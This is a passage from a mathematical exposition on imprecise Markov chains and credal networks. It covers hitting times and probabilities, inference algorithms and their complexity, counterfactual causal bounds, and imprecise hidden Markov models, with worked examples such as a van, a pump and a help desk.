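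Policy iteration, a standard method for decision processes, can therefore compute the bounds. Thomas Krak adapted it to hitting times in *Computing Expected Hitting Times for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2021). For the upper bound, when every permitted matrix is certain to reach the target, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose any permitted matrix.
2. Solve the linear system for the hitting times of this matrix.
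3. In each state, switch to the vertex that gives the largest expected hitting time from the next state. Keep the current row if it is already among the best.
4. If no row has changed, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

Step 2 evaluates nature's policy and step 3 improves it. In the van example, nature has only one row to choose on the way to $b$, so a help desk illustrates this better. Each day, the front desk either works on a ticket, solving it with probability 0.2, or passes it to a specialist. How often it does each is unknown. The specialist keeps the ticket and solves it each day with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. The table shows how the algorithm finds the upper expected time to a solution, starting from a matrix in which the desk always works on the ticket and the specialist solves it with probability 0.5.

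| Round | Front desk | Specialist's daily chance | Days from the desk | Days from the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | works on it | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | works on it | 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | passes it on | 0.1 | 11 | 10 |

After round 1, passing the ticket on looks quicker than keeping it, so only the specialist's row changes. Round 2 gives a time of 10 days for the specialist, so the desk's row changes as well. After round 3, keeping the ticket would leave an expected $0.8\times11=8.8$ days after today and passing it on leaves 10, so the algorithm stops. The upper bounds are 11 days for the desk and 10 for the specialist, and the same method with minima gives lower bounds of 3 and 2. The capped recursion converges much more slowly and still gives 8.9 days for the specialist after twenty passes.

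*Lower and Upper Expected Hitting Times for Weighted Imprecise Markov Chains* (2026) gives each move from $x$ to $y$ a weight $W(x,y)$, such as its cost or duration. The algorithm stays the same except that each move contributes $W(x,y)$ instead of 1, and step 3 compares expected values of $W(x,y)+h(y)$. Each round takes time at least proportional to the cube of the number of states, and the number of rounds depends on the shape of the credal sets.

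### Which states can reach the target

A process may also never reach its target. Under a single matrix $T$, the probability $p(x)$ of ever reaching $A$ is 1 for states in $A$ and satisfies $p(x)=\sum_yT(x,y)p(y)$ elsewhere. The upper and lower hitting probabilities satisfy the same equation with $\overline{T}$ or $\underline{T}$ in place of $T$, and they too are the same under every reading. The constant function 1 always solves these equations, even for a chain that cannot reach its target, so the hitting probabilities are again the smallest nonnegative solutions.

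To compute the probabilities, one first needs to know where they are zero. Sangalli, Reubsaet and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, found that the literature agreed on this for the upper probability, which is positive if at least one permitted matrix can lead to the target. For the lower probability, they compared four definitions of what it means for a state to "lower reach" the target:

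- **Each matrix in its own time:** under every fixed matrix, the process has a positive chance of being in the target after some number of steps, which may differ between matrices.
- **Layers:** start with the target, add every state whose lower probability of moving into the current set is positive, and repeat until the set stops growing. The state must be in the final set.
- **A common time:** there is one number of steps after which every fixed matrix gives a positive chance of being in the target.
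- **A common time for all sequences:** the same, but for every sequence of matrices, so that $[\underline{T}^nI_A](x)>0$ for some $n$.

The first two conditions are equivalent. The common-time condition is stricter, and the condition on all sequences is stricter still. Suppose a courier visits an address once, on either day 1 or day 2, and then leaves for good. The probability that the visit is on day 1 can be anything from 0 to 1. The courier is certain to visit under every matrix, but no single day has a positive probability of a visit under every matrix.

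Another of their examples shows that the last two definitions differ. State 1 leads to the target either directly or through state 2, with unknown probabilities, and the target leads back to state 1. If the process starts in state 1 and always takes the direct route, it is in the target after 1, 3 and 5 steps. If it always takes the detour, it is there after 2 and 5 steps. The process can therefore be in the target after five steps under every fixed matrix. But if the matrix may change between steps, then for any given number of steps, some sequence of matrices keeps the process out of the target at that point.

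A hitting probability doesn't depend on when the process reaches the target, and the lower hitting probability is positive if and only if the first definition holds. The four definitions coincide if the process can never leave the target, as in the test for ergodicity.

### One equation with a unique solution and one without

Consider a process that starts in a state where, on each step, it either stays or leaves for good. If it leaves, it goes to the target or to a dead end with probability 1/2 each. The chance of leaving can be any number from 0 to 1 on each step. The lower hitting probability is 0, because the process may stay forever, and the upper one is 1/2. The equation for the lower probability is $p=\min(p,\tfrac12)$, which every number from 0 to 1/2 solves. The equation for the upper probability is $p=\max(p,\tfrac12)$, which every number from 1/2 to 1 solves.

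By the definition of reachability, the state does not lower reach the target, so its value must be 0. Sangalli and colleagues prove that the lower hitting probability is the only solution of the lower equation once every such state has the value 0. Suppose $q$ is another solution, and let $T^*$ be a fixed matrix that attains the lower probabilities. Since $\underline{T}$ takes a minimum, $q\le T^*q$ at the remaining states. Applying this inequality $m$ times bounds $q$ above by the probability that the chain with matrix $T^*$ reaches the target within $m$ steps, plus the probability that it is still among the remaining states. Every remaining state can reach the target under $T^*$, so the second probability tends to zero as $m$ grows. Hence $q$ is at most the lower hitting probability. Since the lower hitting probability is the smallest solution, the two are equal.

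The argument fails for the upper equation because the matrix that attains the maximum may keep the process in its current state forever. In the example, the false solution $p=1$ satisfies the equation because staying put preserves the value of $p$, even though a process that stays put never reaches the target. The upper solution is unique if the set of states that cannot reach the target is the same under every permitted matrix.

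A further difficulty, shown in an example by Sangalli and colleagues, is that there may be no permitted matrix that attains the upper hitting probability. For each $n\ge2$, one permitted matrix moves the process from its starting state to the target with probability $1/n-1/n^2$ and to a dead end with probability $1/n+1/n^2$. Its hitting probability is $(n-1)/(2n)$, which approaches 1/2 as $n$ grows but never reaches it, so the upper probability is 1/2. The matrices approach one that never moves the process, whose hitting probability is 0.

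### Computing hitting probabilities

Sangalli and colleagues compute both probabilities the same way, by alternately solving a linear system and choosing vertices. No discount factor shrinks the errors, so the first matrix must be chosen more carefully than in a discounted decision process. For the lower probability, it must cut off from the target every state that does not lower reach it, and the layer construction supplies such a matrix. For the upper probability, a matrix from the interior of the set works, because it allows every transition that at least one matrix in the set allows.

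The upper algorithm also needs the rule that a row is kept if it is already among the best. Suppose a state can move to the target, to a dead end or back to itself, with any probabilities. Under the first matrix it moves straight to the target, so its hitting probability is 1. The row that returns the state to itself then ties with the current row, because it also leads to a state with value 1. If the algorithm switched to that row, the chain would stay in that state forever and never reach the target.

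If the set of matrices has $m$ vertices, the algorithm needs at most $m$ rounds, because every round before the last strictly improves the result. Some specially built chains make it visit every vertex. The bound is also very large in ordinary cases, since 50 states with two vertices each give $m = 2^{50}$, about a quadrillion.

The experiments went much better. Sangalli and colleagues generated random chains of 10 and 50 states with different numbers of arrows, and computed each average from 1,000 simulations. They built the credal sets either by mixing a random matrix with 10% of an arbitrary one or by taking the convex hull of random distributions. The average number of rounds never exceeded six, and the most in any simulation was nine.

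With the 10% mixtures, chains in which every state had a direct arrow to every other always took two rounds, because each state can put all of its free probability on the target, or on the dead end for the lower bound, and no later round improves on this. Chains with an intermediate number of arrows took the most rounds, probably because the effect of a good or bad state spreads back only one arrow per round, as it did from the specialist to the front desk. Sangalli and colleagues also constructed a long line of states that takes about as many rounds as it has states. Random graphs contain few such lines, so a model of a long sequential process could take more rounds than the experiments suggest.

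### When the expected wait is infinite

For an ordinary finite chain, the expected hitting time is finite exactly when the process is certain to reach the target. In *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities* (March 2026), Sangalli and colleagues proved that, similarly, an imprecise chain has a finite upper expected hitting time exactly when its lower hitting probability is 1. If the lower probability is 1, every permitted matrix is certain to reach the target and so has a finite expected time. One of these matrices attains the upper expected time, so that time is finite too. If the specialist's daily chance of solving a ticket could be 0, the lower hitting probability would fall to 0 and the upper expected time would rise from 10 days to infinity.

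If lower and upper are exchanged, a finite lower expected hitting time still implies an upper hitting probability of 1, but the converse can fail. In one counterexample, the $n$th matrix moves to the target with probability $1/n$ and to a dead end with probability $1/n^2$. The hitting probability is $n/(n+1)$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so the upper probability is 1. But under every permitted matrix there is a positive probability of never reaching the target, so the expected time is always infinite. The converse can fail only when the set of permitted matrices has infinitely many vertices. With finitely many, some matrix attains the upper probability, and its expected time is finite whenever that probability is 1.

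### The share of time in a state

Hitting times also lead to the share of nights that the van spends in $b$. After a night in $b$, it returns on the next night with probability $q$, and otherwise it needs another $1/p$ nights on average. Under a fixed matrix, the expected time between visits is

$$1+\frac{1-q}{p},$$

which ranges from 5/3 to 5/2 nights. The long-run share of nights in $b$ is the reciprocal, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, like the limiting chance under a fixed matrix.

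To check whether a changing matrix could do better, let $S_k(x)$ be the largest expected number of nights in $b$ out of $k$ nights, starting tonight in garage $x$. Then $S_1=I_b$ and

$$S_{k+1}=I_b+\overline{T}S_k.$$

Starting from $a$, the values are 0, 0.9, 1.35 and 2.025 for one to four nights. Starting from $b$, they are 1, 1.4, 2.10 and 2.65. The value from $b$ is always higher, and the difference settles at 2/3 of a night. The maximum therefore uses $p=0.9$ and $q=0.4$ every time, and each further night eventually adds 0.6. From $a$, the upper expected share is 0.56 over ten nights and 0.596 over a hundred. The lower expected share uses $p=0.6$ and $q=0.1$ and tends to 0.4.

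The single-night bounds of 0.2 and 0.8 are wider than the bounds on the long-run average because a chance of 0.8 on one night requires a chance near 0.2 on the night before, and the average includes both nights.

T'Joens and De Bock call a chain *weakly ergodic* if, for every function of the state, the upper expected time average converges to a limit that does not depend on the starting state. Weak ergodicity keeps two of the three conditions for ergodicity but drops the other, so the group of states with no way out may have a fixed cycle. For example, a van that is certain to change garages every night is weakly ergodic but not ergodic, since it spends exactly half its nights in $b$ in the long run. They also proved that the condition, like the limits, is the same under every reading.

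The difference is large for the van that changes garages with a probability between 0.9 and 1. Its long-run probability bounds for a single night were 0 and 1, which rule nothing out, but its share of nights in $b$ lies between $0.9/1.9\approx0.474$ and $1/1.9\approx0.526$. The machine that might break for good on any day, or never, is not even weakly ergodic, because its upper expected share of working days is 1 if it works today and 0 if it is already broken.

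### Averages along a single path

These bounds are on expected shares, but the manager will see only one sequence of nights. If an ordinary chain has a single group with no way out, the *pointwise ergodic theorem* implies that, with probability 1, the observed share of time in each state converges to its long-run expected value.

An imprecise chain need not have a limit of this kind. The van could use the matrix that favours $b$ until the share of nights it spends there is close to 0.6, then the opposite matrix until the share is close to 0.4, and keep alternating over longer and longer periods. The share would then keep swinging between the two values and never converge. A theorem for imprecise chains can therefore only bound the range in which the share eventually stays.

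*A study of imprecise Markov chains* (2014) proved a theorem of this kind for ergodic chains, covering functions of one state and functions of several successive states. Its bounds are the limits for a single time far in the future, which are 0.2 and 0.8 for the van. *Average Behaviour of Imprecise Markov Chains* (De Bock and T'Joens, 2021) weakened the conditions and tightened the bounds to the limits of the expected averages. Its theorem holds for six types of model. For the van, the tighter bounds put the observed long-run share between 0.4 and 0.6.

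Their result holds "strictly almost surely", a notion from game-theoretic probability that is stronger than having probability 1 under every permitted process. It means a gambler who starts with one unit of money, never goes into debt and takes only bets the model allows can become infinitely rich on every path that violates the bounds.

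## A credal network and its inference algorithms

An imprecise Markov chain describes how one quantity changes over time, but many problems involve several quantities that depend on one another. *Thirty years of credal networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2020) takes an example from an American intelligence estimate, which called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". When asked for a number, its authors gave chances ranging from 20% to 80%. Their reasoning can be represented as a graph of eight yes-or-no variables. An assassination or a coup could change the regime, which could lead to a decision to invade. That decision would lead to a military build-up, propaganda and an attack, and an invasion would depend on the attack and the build-up.

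In a credal network built on this graph, regime change has four credal sets, one for each combination of assassination and coup. Mauá and Cozman trace the earliest credal networks to work by Lamata and Moral around 1990. Later authors usually cite Cozman's 2000 article for the definition.

### One cause and one sign

The smallest useful network has two variables. Suppose a pump's bearing is worn with probability $c$, which lies between 0.2 and 0.4. A pump with a worn bearing vibrates with probability $s$, between 0.7 and 0.9, and a pump with a sound bearing vibrates with probability $t$, between 0.1 and 0.3. An engineer finds the pump vibrating. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bearing is worn is now

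$$P(\text{worn}\mid\text{vibration})=\frac{cs}{cs+(1-c)t}.$$

Each of the three numbers has two end points, which makes eight combinations.

| $s$ | $t$ | Worn, if $c=0.2$ | Worn, if $c=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The probability of a worn bearing therefore lies between 0.37 and 0.86. Observing the vibration raises both bounds but more than doubles the interval's width, because the calculation now depends on two more uncertain numbers.

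Checking the end points of the intervals for $c$, $s$ and $t$ is enough to find the bounds on the posterior probability, even though the posterior is not linear in these numbers. If two of them are fixed, the posterior is a ratio of two linear functions of the third, and such a ratio is monotonic over the interval. We can therefore move each number in turn to one of its end points without making the posterior less extreme. For variables with more than two values, the same argument applies to one credal set at a time, with vertices in place of end points.

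The argument requires each row to vary separately from the others. It fails for the van with a fixed matrix, where the same unknown $p$ applies on both nights.

### The strong extension

Choosing one distribution from every local credal set turns a credal network into an ordinary Bayesian network with a single joint distribution. The *strong extension* is the convex hull of all the joint distributions that such choices produce:

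$$K=\operatorname{conv}\Bigl\{\prod_{i}p(x_i\mid\text{parents of }x_i)\;:\;p(\cdot\mid\text{parents})\in K(\cdot\mid\text{parents})\Bigr\}.$$

The convex hull is necessary because variables that are independent under each of two distributions can be dependent under a mixture of them. Suppose two switches are certainly both on under one distribution and certainly both off under another. They are independent under each distribution, but under an equal mixture of the two, knowing the state of one switch reveals the state of the other. Adding such mixtures makes the set convex and leaves the bounds on every conditional probability unchanged.

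The choice of independence condition affects the bounds. *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two switches, each on with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. Under the strong extension, the probability that both are in the same position lies between 0.50 and 0.52. Epistemic irrelevance requires only that learning the position of one switch does not change the credal set for the other, and it widens the range to between 5/11 and 5/9 (about 0.45 to 0.56).

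Mauá and Cozman prove that every combination of local vertices is a vertex of the strong extension, so the number of vertices is the product of the local counts. The pump has $2^3=8$ combinations. The tables for the 1951 graph have 18 rows, and an interval in each row would give $2^{18}$ combinations, about 262,000. In *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks*, da Rocha and Cozman (2013) describe a network with only four variables, one of which is the child of the other three. If every variable has three values and every credal set has three vertices, there are $3^{30}$ combinations, about 206 trillion. Each combination is a Bayesian network that needs its own sum over the unobserved variables.

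### Passing intervals with 2U

For some graphs, a program can find the exact bounds without listing combinations. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon's 2U algorithm (1998) does this for networks in which every variable has two values and the graph is a *polytree*, meaning it has no loops even if one ignores the direction of the arrows. 2U adapts Judea Pearl's method for Bayesian networks, in which neighbouring variables exchange messages. A message between two-valued variables amounts to one number in Pearl's method and is an interval in 2U.

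A message from a child to its parent gives the range of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence on the child's side if the parent is true, divided by the probability of that evidence if the parent is false. For the vibrating pump, this ratio lies between $0.7/0.3\approx2.33$ and $0.9/0.1=9$. A message from a parent to its child gives the range of the parent's probability given all the evidence not on the child's side.

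The algorithm combines the messages using odds. The bearing's odds of being worn start between $0.2/0.8=0.25$ and $0.4/0.6\approx0.67$. Multiplying the lower odds by the lower ratio gives odds of 0.58, or a probability of 0.37, and the upper values give odds of 6, or a probability of 0.86. A second child with its own evidence would contribute another ratio to the product.

Now suppose nobody sees the pump, but a sensor can raise an alarm. It does so with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 if the pump vibrates and between 0.1 and 0.2 if it does not. The alarm goes off, which gives the vibration variable a likelihood ratio $\lambda$ between 4 and 9. The message from the vibration variable to the bearing has to average over whether the pump is vibrating:

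$$\frac{\lambda s+(1-s)}{\lambda t+(1-t)}.$$

The minimum is 1.63, at $\lambda=4$, $s=0.7$ and $t=0.3$, and the maximum is 4.56, at $\lambda=9$, $s=0.9$ and $t=0.1$. The probability of a worn bearing then lies between 0.29 and 0.75. If a loose mounting could also cause vibration, the algorithm would average the rows of the vibration table over the probability of a loose mounting, trying both ends of that probability's interval.

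Each message has only two end points because the variables are two-valued. The network has no loops, so the evidence on different sides of a variable depends on different tables, and the worst case on one side never conflicts with the worst case on the other. Two messages per arrow are enough to bound every variable in the network. According to Fagiuoli and Zaffalon, the running time is linear in the size of the network if the maximum number of parents is fixed. The condition matters because a variable with $m$ parents has $2^m$ rows in its table.

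When a variable has three values, a message becomes a region of a plane, and the number of its corners can multiply at every step. Loops cause a different problem. In the 1951 graph, the decision to invade affects an invasion through both the attack and the build-up. Messages along these two routes depend on some of the same tables, but the choice that is worst for one route may not be worst for the other.

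### How hard the exact problem is

Outside the cases that 2U covers, exact bounds in credal networks are usually intractable. Finding them is *NP-hard* even on polytrees, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

The proof in *Credal networks* (de Campos and Cozman, 2008) starts from the problem of finding the largest number of clauses that can hold at once, given a list of $m$ clauses about yes-or-no variables. In the network, each of these variables may have any probability from 0 to 1. A counter starts at a number from 0 to $m$, each equally likely, and is updated at each variable in turn. If its value is the number of a clause that the current variable makes true, it drops to 0. Otherwise it stays the same. When $k$ clauses hold, the counter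 ends at 0 with probability $(1+k)/(m+1)$, so the upper probability of ending at 0 gives the largest possible $k$. With the clauses "$x$ or $y$", "not $x$ or $y$" and "not $y$", at most two can hold, and the upper probability is 3/4.

Da Rocha and Cozman argue for the same result from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the integers in a list add up to a given total. Their argument has a gap, because each variable in their network needs more values than the sum of all the integers, and that sum can be exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write the integers down. The counter in the other proof needs only $m+1$ values.

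The problem is still hard when the number of values per variable is fixed. Mauá and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard in a tree, where every variable has at most one parent, even if only one variable has three values and the rest have two.

In graphs with many loops, the sum that any Bayesian network requires is a second difficulty, on top of the choice of vertices. Cozman and Mauá, in *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks*, build a network for deciding whether the first $k$ variables of a logical formula can be set so that most settings of the remaining variables make it true. They give each of the first $k$ variables a probability anywhere from 0 to 1, and each of the rest a probability of exactly 1/2. The upper probability of the formula exceeds 1/2 exactly when such a setting exists. Choosing vertices corresponds to searching for that setting, and the sum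 corresponds to counting over the other variables. Questions of this form define the complexity class NP^PP, where PP covers the counting part alone.

The table shows the cost of computing a conditional probability, or its bounds. *Treewidth* measures how far a graph is from being a tree.

| Graph | Bayesian network | Credal network |
|---|---|---|
| Polytree, two values per variable | polynomial | polynomial, by 2U |
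| Tree, one variable with three values | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Polytree, or bounded treewidth | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Any graph | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |

Some restricted queries are easier. In a tree without evidence, computing the bounds takes polynomial time, however many values each variable can take. The van's chain is a credal network of this kind when its matrix may change every night. The network has the shape of a line, and the backward recursion computes its bounds.

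Approximating the bounds is also hard in general. Mauá and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed accuracy when the number of values per variable is unlimited, even on polytrees. If the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded, a *fully polynomial-time approximation scheme* can find the bounds to within any error $\varepsilon > 0$ in time polynomial in the size of the network and in $1/\varepsilon$.

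### Eliminating combinations

The scheme comes from an exact method, variable elimination with pruning. Ordinary variable elimination sums out the unobserved variables one at a time, which avoids constructing the whole joint distribution. The credal version keeps a list of partial results, one for each combination of vertices considered so far, and discards those that cannot lead to the optimum.

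To find an upper probability, the algorithm computes, for each combination, the probability $q$ of the evidence together with the queried event and the probability $r$ of the evidence without the event. The posterior is $q/(q+r)$, so the algorithm can discard a combination if another has at least as large a $q$ and no larger an $r$. For the pump, the combination $c=0.4$, $s=0.9$, $t=0.1$ has $q=0.36$ and $r=0.06$. No other combination has a larger $q$ or a smaller $r$, so the algorithm discards the other seven. In a larger network, $q$ and $r$ are functions of the variables still to be summed out, and the algorithm can discard a combination only if another is at least as good for all values of those variables.

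The approximation scheme also discards combinations that are only slightly better than one it keeps. Every combination it keeps still corresponds to an actual choice of vertices, so the approximate bounds lie inside the exact ones. Mauá and Cozman note that, despite its theoretical guarantee, the scheme is in practice only about as fast as the exact version, because its running time contains large constants.

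Da Rocha and Cozman's version of variable elimination keeps the rows of each table separate for as long as possible and removes every partial result that is not a vertex. They tested it on an 18-variable network for diagnosing why a car will not start, after giving two of the variables three values and adding two-vertex credal sets throughout. The algorithm examined 3,490 vertices out of more than a billion candidates. Listing every candidate could not handle the query.

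*Branch and bound* discards whole groups of combinations at once. It fixes the vertices of some credal sets and then uses a fast, rough method to bound the result over the remaining choices. If a search for the pump's upper probability has already found 0.86, and the bound shows that nothing with $c=0.2$ can exceed 0.7, the search can skip four of the eight combinations. The result is exact if the search finishes, and a search that stops early still gives the best value found so far and a bound on how much better the true optimum could be.

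### Inner and outer bounds

In their work on branch and bound, Rocha and Cozman distinguish *outer* approximations, which contain the exact interval, from *inner* approximations, which lie within it. Someone who acts on the worst case may make an unnecessary repair when relying on outer bounds, or miss a necessary one when relying on inner bounds.

Tessem's interval propagation (1992) replaces every set-valued message with an upper and a lower limit for each value of the variable. This loses information about how the values depend on one another, as in the interval Markov chains, and gives outer bounds. Another method removes arrows until the graph is a polytree, then runs 2U, and can also give outer bounds.

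Loopy 2U leaves the loops in place and passes messages round them repeatedly until the messages stop changing or time runs out. The original version works only with two-valued variables. The generalized version replaces each variable that has more values with a group of two-valued ones, and *Generalized loopy 2U* (2008) proves that an equivalent two-valued network always exists and can be constructed in polynomial time. The method is fast, but it can count the same evidence more than once as messages travel round a loop, so its interval may be too wide at one end and too narrow at the other.

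Iterated linear programming instead starts with any permitted distribution in every row. It then optimises one variable's table while the others stay fixed, so each step is a linear program. The algorithm moves from variable to variable until nothing improves. For the pump's upper bound, starting from the middle of each interval gives 0.63. Optimising the bearing's table raises this to 0.73, and then optimising the vibration table raises it to the exact value of 0.86.

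Every value that the algorithm finds comes from a permitted network, so its bounds are inner bounds, meaning that the interval between them lies within the true one. The algorithm can also get stuck at a local optimum. Suppose the two switches are each on with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and the aim is to maximise the chance that they are in the same position. If the search starts with both probabilities at 0.6, the chance is 0.52, and changing either probability alone lowers it. The true maximum is 0.58, with both at 0.3. Restarting from several random points makes such failures less likely.

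One advantage of this method is that it works directly with constraints. For example, if a variable has 21 values and 20 of them each have probability at most 1/21, a short list of inequalities describes its credal set, but the set has more than a million vertices. Methods that need a list of vertices are impractical for such a set.

The tutorial *Credal Networks* (Cozman and Mauá, 2020) calls iterated linear programming the best-performing approximate algorithm. *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas, 2020) measured its accuracy on random networks small enough for an exact method. The average error was 0.61% on trees, 0.03% on polytrees and 0.026% on graphs with loops. Within one minute, the algorithm could handle trees with up to 141 observed variables, polytrees with up to 92 and graphs with loops with up to 38. Nobody can check the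 error on the largest of these networks, since exact methods fail there, and any error would make the computed interval too narrow.

### Debris flows in a mountain basin

Cozman and Mauá's tutorial describes a credal network that Antonucci and colleagues applied to debris flows, which are sudden slides of mud, rock and water. The network has more than twenty variables, including rainfall, soil, slope and land use. It measures the hazard by predicting the thickness of the debris that could start to move. Antonucci's team ran it in simulations of the Acquarossa Creek basin, which covers 1.6 square kilometres.

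The tables combine physics, data and expert judgement. A formula gives the thickness of debris that water could move from the water's depth, the size of the grains and the slope. An expert judged the probability of grain sizes between 10 and 100 to be between 0.1 and 0.2. Records supplied other intervals through the *imprecise Dirichlet model*. If an outcome occurs $n$ times in $N$ records, this model gives its probability the interval

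$$\left[\frac{n}{N+\sigma},\ \frac{n+\sigma}{N+\sigma}\right],$$

where the constant $\sigma$ sets the degree of caution. One entry in the tables, for soil that absorbs little water, runs from 0.0988 to 0.1235. With $\sigma=2$, 8 occurrences in 79 records would give exactly this interval. Ten times as many records in the same proportion would shrink its width from 0.025 to 0.0025.

### Causal models with unobserved causes

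Some intervals in *structural causal models* stay wide no matter how many records there are. In these models, each observed variable is a fixed function of its observed parents and an unobserved cause. All the randomness comes from the unobserved causes, and the data only partly determine their distribution.

Zaffalon and colleagues showed that the observed data impose linear constraints on the distribution of each unobserved cause. For each cause, the distributions that satisfy these constraints form a credal set. These sets and the fixed functions, which act as tables of zeros and ones, make up a credal network, so algorithms for credal networks can answer causal questions.

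The figures in one of their examples could come from a medical trial in which 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recover. The unobserved cause is the patient's type. Suppose there are three types: those who always recover, those who never recover, and those who recover only if treated. The first type must make up 40% of patients, and the first and third together 60%, so treatment helps exactly 20%.

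The answer depends on the assumption that treatment harms nobody. Adding a fourth type, patients who recover only if untreated, gives the constraints

$$\text{always}+\text{helped}=0.6,\qquad \text{always}+\text{harmed}=0.4.$$

The share of patients whom treatment helps can now be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. A lawyer might ask how likely it is that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without treatment. The probability of this *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened otherwise, is the helped share divided by 0.6, which lies between 1/3 and 1. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

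The trial assigned treatment at random, so the recovery rate would be 0.6 if everyone received treatment. Suppose instead that doctors chose whom to treat and treated half the patients, with the same recovery rates as in the trial. The patient's type may then have influenced the choice of treatment. We know that 30% of all patients were treated and recovered, but we don't know how the untreated half would have fared with treatment. The recovery rate if everyone were treated therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.8.

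The conversion to a credal network is exact if each observed variable depends on only one unobserved cause, although one cause may affect several variables. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables that a single cause affects. Merging unobserved causes puts other models into this form, but a merged cause has an exponentially larger set of values.

To answer a counterfactual question, the method duplicates the observed variables. One copy represents what happened and the other what would have happened, and both depend on the same unobserved causes. Zaffalon and colleagues tested this on an example by Balke and Pearl, who had calculated a counterfactual probability of 0.79 from a fully specified model. The credal network gave the same number from the distribution of the observed variables alone. When they also dropped the assumption about one variable's function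 and changed observed probabilities of 0 and 1 to 0.01 and 0.99, the answer widened to an interval from 0.75 to 0.85.

### Later work on counterfactual bounds

Exact inference is as hard for these networks as for other credal networks, so later work has looked for faster methods. Zaffalon and colleagues proposed one in 2021, which *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes step by step. The algorithm starts with a random distribution for the unobserved causes, estimates their values for every record, recalculates the distribution from the estimates, and repeats the last two steps until the model fits the data. Runs from different starting points can produce different models that fit equally well. The smallest and largest answers across runs serve as bounds, and about 20 runs are usually enough to get close to the exact bounds. These are inner bounds, since another run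 might find a model with a more extreme answer. *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (2023) combines this algorithm with the conversion to credal networks and adds credible intervals for the quality of the approximation.

*Causal computations in Semi Markovian Structural Causal Models using divide and conquer* (2025) keeps the explicit credal set for each unobserved cause and bounds a query by evaluating it in the models that these sets allow. Two papers from 2026 state the problem without reference to credal networks. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) defines the target as the tightest bound that the observed distribution permits on a counterfactual. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) singles out linear queries, which are weighted sums of the probabilities of counterfactual events, possibly divided by a probability that the data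 determine. The share of patients whom treatment helps is a linear query, and so is the lawyer's question, where the divisor is the observed recovery rate of 0.6. With a single unobserved cause, one linear program finds the exact bounds for such a query.

Counterfactual questions also arise in decision processes, where one may ask what would have followed a different action, given the transition that did occur. These questions are hard to answer because a causal model of a process with $n$ states needs $n^k$ possible mechanisms to cover $k$ state-action pairs, which is almost ten million for five states and ten pairs. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) avoids searching over these mechanisms by using closed-form bounds on each counterfactual transition probability. The bounds define a decision process with intervals for its transition probabilities, which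 can be used to answer the counterfactual question.

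## Tracking a hidden state with set-valued probabilities

Suppose the manager can no longer see which garage the van is in and has only a tracker, which shows $a$ or $b$ each night. The tracker shows $b$ with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 if the van is in $b$, and between 0.1 and 0.2 if the van is in $a$. The van moves as before, with $p$ between 0.6 and 0.9 and $q$ between 0.1 and 0.4, and it is equally likely to start in either garage. The tracker has shown $b$ on nights 1 and 2, and the manager wants to know where the van was on each of those nights.

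An *imprecise hidden Markov model* consists of a chain of hidden states, a noisy observation of each state, and credal sets for the transitions and the observations. Its graph is a tree, with an arrow from each hidden state to the next and another to its observation. The version with exact probabilities is a standard tool for recognising speech and text. With credal sets, the modeller also has to choose a definition of independence. The strong extension is one option, and *epistemic irrelevance* is a weaker one.

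### Epistemic irrelevance

A variable $X$ is epistemically irrelevant to $Y$ given $Z$ if learning $X$ as well as $Z$ leaves the credal set for $Y$ unchanged. In terms of lower expectations,

$$\underline{E}[f(Y)\mid x,z]=\underline{E}[f(Y)\mid z]\quad\text{for every } f,\ x \text{ and } z.$$

The strong extension requires independence under every vertex of the joint credal set, whereas irrelevance restricts only the set as a whole. For trees, de Cooman, Hermans and colleagues (2010) assume in *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* that once a variable's parent is known, its non-descendants are irrelevant to the variable and its descendants. They then use the largest joint credal set that meets this condition.

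One of their examples shows how the two assumptions differ. In terms of the van, suppose for now that the moves have exact probabilities, $p=0.8$ and $q=0.2$. A driver confirms that the van spent night 2 in $b$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it spent night 1 in $a$ is $0.4/(0.4+0.1)=0.8$. The manager then looks up what the tracker showed on night 2. Under the strong extension, the chance stays at 0.8, because the reading depends only on where the van was that night, which the manager already knows. Under epistemic irrelevance, the chance becomes an interval from 0.78 to 0.82 if the tracker showed $b$, and from 0.67 to 0.89 if it showed $a$.

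The interval appears because irrelevance lets the tracker's accuracy depend on where the van came from. Irrelevance holds here because the credal set for the reading is the same after a night in $a$ as after a night in $b$. But the joint set includes a distribution in which the tracker shows $b$ with probability 0.9 if the van came from $a$ and 0.8 if it stayed in $b$, and under that distribution the reading is evidence about night 1. The history-dependent interpretation of an imprecise Markov chain allows the same freedom. Irrelevance can also hold in one direction only. In this example, given the garage on night 2, the garage on night 1 is irrelevant to the reading, but the reading is not irrelevant to the garage on night 1. When an interval widens whatever the observation turns out to be, the effect is called *dilation*.

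### Passing messages up the tree

De Cooman and colleagues found an exact algorithm for trees under epistemic irrelevance. It handles conditioning by searching for a number. Let $e$ be the evidence, let $I_e$ equal 1 if the evidence occurs and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be the quantity of interest. Under a single distribution,

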